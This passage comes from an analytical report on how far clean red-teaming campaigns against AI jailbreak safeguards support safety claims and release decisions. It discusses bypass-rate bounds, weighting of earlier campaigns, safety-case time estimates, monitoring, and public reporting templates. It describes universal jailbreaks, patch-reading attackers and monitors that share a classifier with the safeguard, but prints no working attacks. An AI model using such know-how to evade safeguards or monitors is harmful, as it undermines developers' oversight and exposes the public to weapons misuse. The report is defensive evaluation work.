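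A change in how participants got access could have lowered the rate even if the safeguard did not improve. In the first two campaigns, each query used up credits that Anthropic had supplied. In the last two, queries were free, so the same number of successful attacks may be spread over more queries.

Anthropic built the two-stage system mainly to cut computing costs rather than to repair the previous one. The new system had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities, and red teamers took less time on average to find each one.

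ReliaSoft says the Crow-AMSAA model is for tracking improvement within a phase of testing, not from one phase to the next. CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, advises against using such a model to assess the latest version if changes between versions have made the curve fit badly. The curve fits Anthropic's four counts well, but a curve with two adjustable numbers will fit many sets of four counts. The National Academies say the assumptions behind growth models need independent support, and that US military systems developed using these models have often proved unreliable in operation.

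A patch can also introduce new weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red teaming that faults in the surrounding infrastructure can create effective jailbreaks, even when the classifier works. They recommend testing the complete system and repeating human red teaming regularly. The growth curve does not account for a patch that improves the classifier but breaks its connection to the model.

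In software repair, stopping the original attack can be weak evidence that a patch works. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote patches for 112 software vulnerabilities, and 90% of them stopped the known exploit. Yet about one in three of these would have failed tests that reflected what the software's maintainers wanted. Some of the failing patches may have been secure but broken in other ways.

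In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair five programs in repeated rounds. The attacking agent could read each patch before responding. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent had changed the code. In one round that the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack.

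The 115 wins are not a count of bypassed patches, because the attacker also won a round if the repair stopped the program from building or working properly. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, and the rounds weren't independent, since the agents continued from one to the next. Separate tests give a better measure of weaknesses that remain after a repair. At least one other tested exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 periods (18%) after the original exploit had stopped working, though some of those periods covered unfinished repairs.

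The study concerns software, and people who attack a commercial AI safeguard usually can't read its patches. They can still send queries and see which ones it now blocks. A patch to an openly published classifier would give attackers nearly as much information as Heldt and colleagues' attacker had. Even without a patch, old evidence weakens as researchers publish attacks that the original testers didn't have.

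No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply growth models to AI red teaming. The closest is perhaps *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which argues that a language model's reliability in one limited area of use depends on whether developers have catalogued enough of the ways it fails. It proposes estimating how many they need to catalogue from the rate at which new ones appear. That could work for ordinary errors in a fixed kind of task, but attackers can look for failures outside the catalogue.

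### Keeping part of the old record

Partial pooling is a compromise between discarding the old trials and counting them in full. In a hierarchical model, each version of the safeguard has its own bypass probability, drawn from a shared distribution. Results from earlier versions help estimate that distribution, which serves as the prior for the new version. The old results have a large influence on the new estimate when bypass probabilities vary little between versions, but the new version's own trials dominate when they vary widely.

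A simpler method, the power prior, multiplies the old counts by a weight between 0 and 1. Anthropic's first three campaigns had five full bypasses in 1.49 million queries. With a weight of 10%, they count as half a bypass in 149,000 queries. The table combines these weighted counts with the 198,000 clean attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard, starting from a uniform prior on the bypass rate.

| Weight on the three earlier systems | 95% limit on full bypasses, per million attempts |
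|---|---|
| 0% | 15 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 6.2 |

The latest campaign alone gives a limit of 15 in a million, which is high mainly because the campaign was short. Including a record with five bypasses lowers the limit because the bypass rate in that record, 3.4 in a million, is well below 15 in a million.

The right weight is hard to determine from the data. The four systems' vulnerability counts vary only slightly more than they would by chance, so a hierarchical model fitted to them alone would pool them heavily. But four small counts are also consistent with large differences between the systems. The developer therefore has to judge the weight from the patch itself, giving a high weight if it is a narrow rule against one technique and a low weight if it is a new architecture.

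Suppose Anthropic makes a modest patch to the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard and gives the last campaign a weight of 50% and the three earlier ones 10%. The limit is then 16 in a million before new testing, and 13 in a million after 50,000 new attempts with no bypass. If only the new attempts counted, the limit would be 60 in a million.

These limits barely account for the possibility that a patch opens an easy bypass. A developer can add that possibility separately. If there is a 5% chance that the patch created a serious new weakness, the record from before the patch alone can't support more than 95% confidence in any low bound, however long it is.

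A short test after the patch can detect an easy bypass. If there is a 5% chance that the patch introduced a weakness that lets through 1% of the red team's attempts, 299 attempts with no bypass reduce that chance to about 0.3%. The old trials then provide evidence about rare bypasses, and the new ones check whether the patch introduced an easy one.

The developer can also rerun the old attempts on the patched version with little effort, because a program can do it. If any of them now gets through, the patch has made the safeguard worse in at least one respect. If none does, the patched version still blocks what the red team tried before. But the red team chose those attempts in response to what the old version blocked and allowed, and might have tried others if the patched version had behaved differently.

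## What may a developer claim and decide after a clean campaign?

After a red-teaming campaign finds no bypass, the developer has to describe the result publicly and decide whether to release the model. Published advice differs on how to do this. Kaur wants an upper bound on the harm rate, stated with its unit and assumptions. Clymer and colleagues would estimate how much time the safeguard adds to an attack. Anthropic and Vassilev assume that a bypass exists and focus on increasing the resources an attacker needs and limiting the damage.

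### Reporting a bound and acting on it

A bound doesn't tell the developer whether the risk is low enough to release the model. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of two mistakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is then the cheaper choice if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. The odds after a test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the test has to give a likelihood ratio of at most

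τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. This sets the threshold τ at 0.01, so a clean result must be at least 100 times less probable for an unsafe model than for an acceptable one. Kaur compares a suspected harm rate with half that rate and calculates that the regulator needs 914 clean trials at a suspected rate of 1% and 92,096 at 0.01%. Her first version rounds down, and the smallest whole numbers that meet the threshold are 915 and 92,097.

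The table shows how these numbers change with the regulator's assumptions.

| Assumptions | Clean trials, suspected rate 1% | Clean trials, suspected rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur's example | 915 | 92,097 |
| Missed danger 10,000 times as costly as a delay | 1,829 | about 184,000 |
| Prior odds of 13 to 1 that the model is unsafe | 1,424 | about 143,000 |
| Acceptable rate a hundredth of the suspected one | 463 | about 46,500 |

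Making a missed danger 100 times worse only doubles the number of trials needed, because that number depends on the logarithm of the harm. Making the suspected rate 100 times lower multiplies the number by about 100. A company board's estimate of how bad a disaster would be therefore affects the size of the test far less than its estimate of the suspected rate, which is also harder to justify.

The comparison with half the suspected rate doesn't suit the decision well either. If releasing a model with a 1% harm rate is 100 times worse than a delay, a model with a 0.5% rate is unlikely to be acceptable. The regulator should first decide what rate it would accept, then work out how many trials that requires.

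The rule also works when each trial is a whole campaign. If each campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, three independent clean campaigns meet the 0.01 threshold. If each would instead break an acceptable system 85% of the time, and the 90% figure stays the same, the regulator needs 12 clean campaigns.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for developers to complete for each model and type of harm. The first entries define the test: the harm and how someone might cause it, whether the testers used a fixed list or adapted their attacks, and what counts as a trial. The developer then gives exact counts of trials and harmful results in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation between related prompts.

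Under the template, a developer reports both the exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound calculated from the raw counts and an upper bound from a statistical model of the correlation. Putting a reduced "effective" number of trials into the exact formula would be a mistake, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

Other entries cover the strength of the evidence, including the cost ratio and prior odds behind τ, and how often the procedure succeeds against unsafe and acceptable systems. The developer also reports how closely the test prompts resemble real use and how the model responds to kinds of attack left out of its training. Finally, if the suspected rate is too low for any feasible number of trials to settle, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

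Kaur says that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. That seems too optimistic, because the success rate against acceptable systems is hard to estimate. She also knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare test prompts with. Many developers would have to leave those entries blank. The blanks would still be useful, because readers could see which parts of the argument lack measurements.

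### Reporting how much time an attack takes

Clymer and colleagues give an example of a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated threshold. Their example covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the developer has to argue separately that the model wouldn't help more capable groups cause the same harm.

The calculation starts with a set of harmful requests that threat experts consider representative. Red teamers work through the requests in any order, trying to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

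The system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals, because real bans would interrupt this work and make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves into E(r), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

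Next, experts estimate p_pre(t), the chance that a novice who spends time t causes the harm with an unprotected model. If such a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguard adds E(r) to that time without changing the chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The annual risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from one success, and f describes how long novices persist before giving up. The developer calculates R with the protected model and with no AI at all, and the difference is the risk the protected model adds. (For the case with no AI, the paper's printed formula uses the unprotected model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

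Suppose 20 novices a year try to cause some harm, and each one who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the work takes 30 days and half of them persist, so one succeeds a year on average. If the safeguard adds 40 days and only a tenth persist for all 70, the average is 0.2 successes a year. Without AI, the work would take 90 days and a twentieth would persist, giving 0.1. The protected model therefore adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 0.9 for the unprotected one.

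These figures are easier for a board to use than a bypass probability. But when nobody fulfils all the requests, the red team hasn't measured how long that takes, and the developer has to extrapolate. In the Sonnet 4.5 campaign, the upper bound on the rate of full bypasses was one per 580 hours. At a constant rate of one per 580 hours, 13% of novices who are willing to try for 80 hours would succeed, but treating 580 hours as a fixed delay would imply that none do. The developer therefore has to use the whole distribution of E(r), including the lucky attackers, and a clean campaign provides very little information about it.

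The model also assumes that attempts are independent, but one published jailbreak could help every novice at once. Clymer and colleagues handle this with policies for the period after release. The developer releases the AI model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps paying red teamers while it is in use. The red teamers can spend months on an attack and search the internet and black markets for methods. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. OpenAI already does some of this continuous testing with UK AISI, which has worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards since 2025 in an ongoing effort that isn't tied to one launch.

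Clymer and colleagues checked whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices already partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the faster pace possible without safeguards. In the example, the annual risk took three months to exceed the threshold, which would leave time for a one-month response.

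The three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak makes the news. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably won't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after the US government's order on Fable 5. That response time would meet the one-month limit, but some cyberattacks take hours.

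They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main advantage over a bare count of hours is that readers can see which assumptions connect those hours to harm.

### Assuming that a bypass exists

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* defends the company's strategy of keeping jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or expensive and using monitoring to catch the rest. Anthropic says this makes the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

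Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Vassilev recommends something similar for all guardrails. Red teams would constantly search for new attacks, developers would update the guardrails after each discovery, and organisations would prioritise limiting damage and recovering quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described a layered approach of combining blocking safeguards with monitoring.

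Detecting jailbreaks quickly can greatly reduce exposure to them. Suppose attackers find one new universal jailbreak a year, and each works until the developer stops it. Stopping each one in one day instead of 30 reduces the days of exposure as much as making jailbreaks 30 times rarer would. To show that jailbreaks were 30 times rarer, a red team would need about 30 times as many clean trials.

Kaur's rule gives a similar result. If monitoring prevents the harm from 90% of successful bypasses, the loss from a missed danger falls from 100 times the loss from a delay to 10 times. At a suspected bypass rate of 1%, the developer then needs 458 clean trials instead of 915. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring stops at least 90% of bypasses in time, the developer would have to run 29 planted attacks and catch them all in time.

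Those 29 attacks have to resemble the ones that get past the safeguard. If the monitor uses the same classifier as the safeguard, an attack that the classifier scores as harmless will get past both. A developer should therefore test the monitor with attacks that have already got past the classifier.

Anthropic's argument is also hard to prove wrong unless the company commits to numbers. Anthropic already expects jailbreaks, so finding one doesn't count against the argument. A detection target, such as stopping 90% of successful attacks within a day, would be testable, but the statement gives no detection rate or response time. By its account, Anthropic learned of the disputed technique from the government and a report, and it doesn't say whether its own monitoring flagged the researchers. Even if it didn't, that may not be a failure, since Anthropic considers their results harmless.

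### What developers and testers publish

The paper on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard comes closer to Kaur's template than most disclosures. Cunningham and colleagues report the estimated hours, the number of attempts, the vulnerabilities and the observed rate, but no upper confidence limit. In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic reports only that "thousands of hours" of testing found no universal jailbreak.

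UK AISI usually reports how long its red team took to find a jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, says that the time the team took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the team, gives times of 10 minutes and seven hours, six months apart. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied.

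These times are easy to understand, but a single search gives only a rough estimate of the average. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate and one search takes six hours, the 95% interval for the average search time runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. The 40-fold rise is more convincing. If each model was searched once and both were equally strong, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only 2.4% of the time. But two searches couldn't show whether the true improvement was fourfold or 400-fold.

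Some UK AISI reports don't test safeguards. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the testers switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so a reader can't infer a bypass probability from the result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external attacks. That comparison can be true even if both models are easy to break. The gain also may not last. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the next version's refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

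The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, reports the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt independently had a 1.4% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. These percentages aren't comparable with the one-in-66,000 bound from the Sonnet 4.5 campaign, because that bound was for a single method that answered all eight questions.

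None of these figures is an upper bound on the probability of a bypass. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest, but it is a bound on cost. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also published a minimum standard of defences developers already use. A developer could meet such a standard without knowing the probability of a bypass.

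### A report on the Sonnet 4.5 campaign

A shortened version of Kaur's template, filled in for this campaign, would look like this.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Event | One strategy gets all eight CBRN questions answered with at least half of an unprotected model's detail |
| Procedure | Paid red teamers with direct access, free to adapt their attacks |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
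| Full bypasses | 0 |
| Partial bypasses | 1 attack that answered six or seven questions, found in 30 hours |
| 95% upper bound per hour, at a constant rate | 1 in 580 |
| 95% upper bound per attempt, if attempts are independent | 1 in 66,000 |
| 95% upper bound for another campaign like it | 95% |
| Correlation between attempts | No published estimate |
| Campaign's success rate against unsafe and acceptable systems | No published estimate |
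| Related evidence | Outside experts found universal jailbreaks of the earlier two-stage system, which its bounty programme had missed |

A short public statement could read:

> Paid red teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this safeguard. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight weapons questions, but one person found a method that got answers to more than five. If full bypasses turn up at a constant rate for people with similar skills and access, the rate is at most one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence. Nobody has measured how often a campaign like this misses a bypass.

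The developer may not say that the safeguard has no bypass, or that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below one per 580 hours. It also shouldn't say "no universal jailbreak" without giving the definition, because the partial bypass would count as universal under the paper's footnote. It should give the one-in-66,000 figure only with the words "if attempts are independent", because the attempts almost certainly weren't independent.

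The result doesn't support a claim that the safeguard will last a year. If the hourly rate of full bypasses were at its upper bound, fifty people who each spent 80 hours attacking the safeguard would find about seven on average. Novices would probably do worse than paid red teamers, but the campaign didn't measure by how much. The result also applies only to the version the red team attacked and to weapons questions like the eight it used.

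To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs to know how often the campaign would break an unsafe system and how often it would break an acceptable one. Nobody has published either rate. With Kaur's illustrative rates of 90% for an unsafe system and 10% for an acceptable one, this clean campaign lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Releasing the model is then the better choice only if the harm from releasing an unsafe model is at most nine times the harm from delaying an acceptable one. If the campaign would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, that limit falls to 1.5 times.

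A developer that accepts the 90% and 10% rates but considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay shouldn't release the model on this evidence. It could run two more independent campaigns and release the model if both were clean. Or it could show that its monitoring prevents the harm from at least 91% of successful bypasses, which would require the monitoring to catch 32 planted attacks without a miss.
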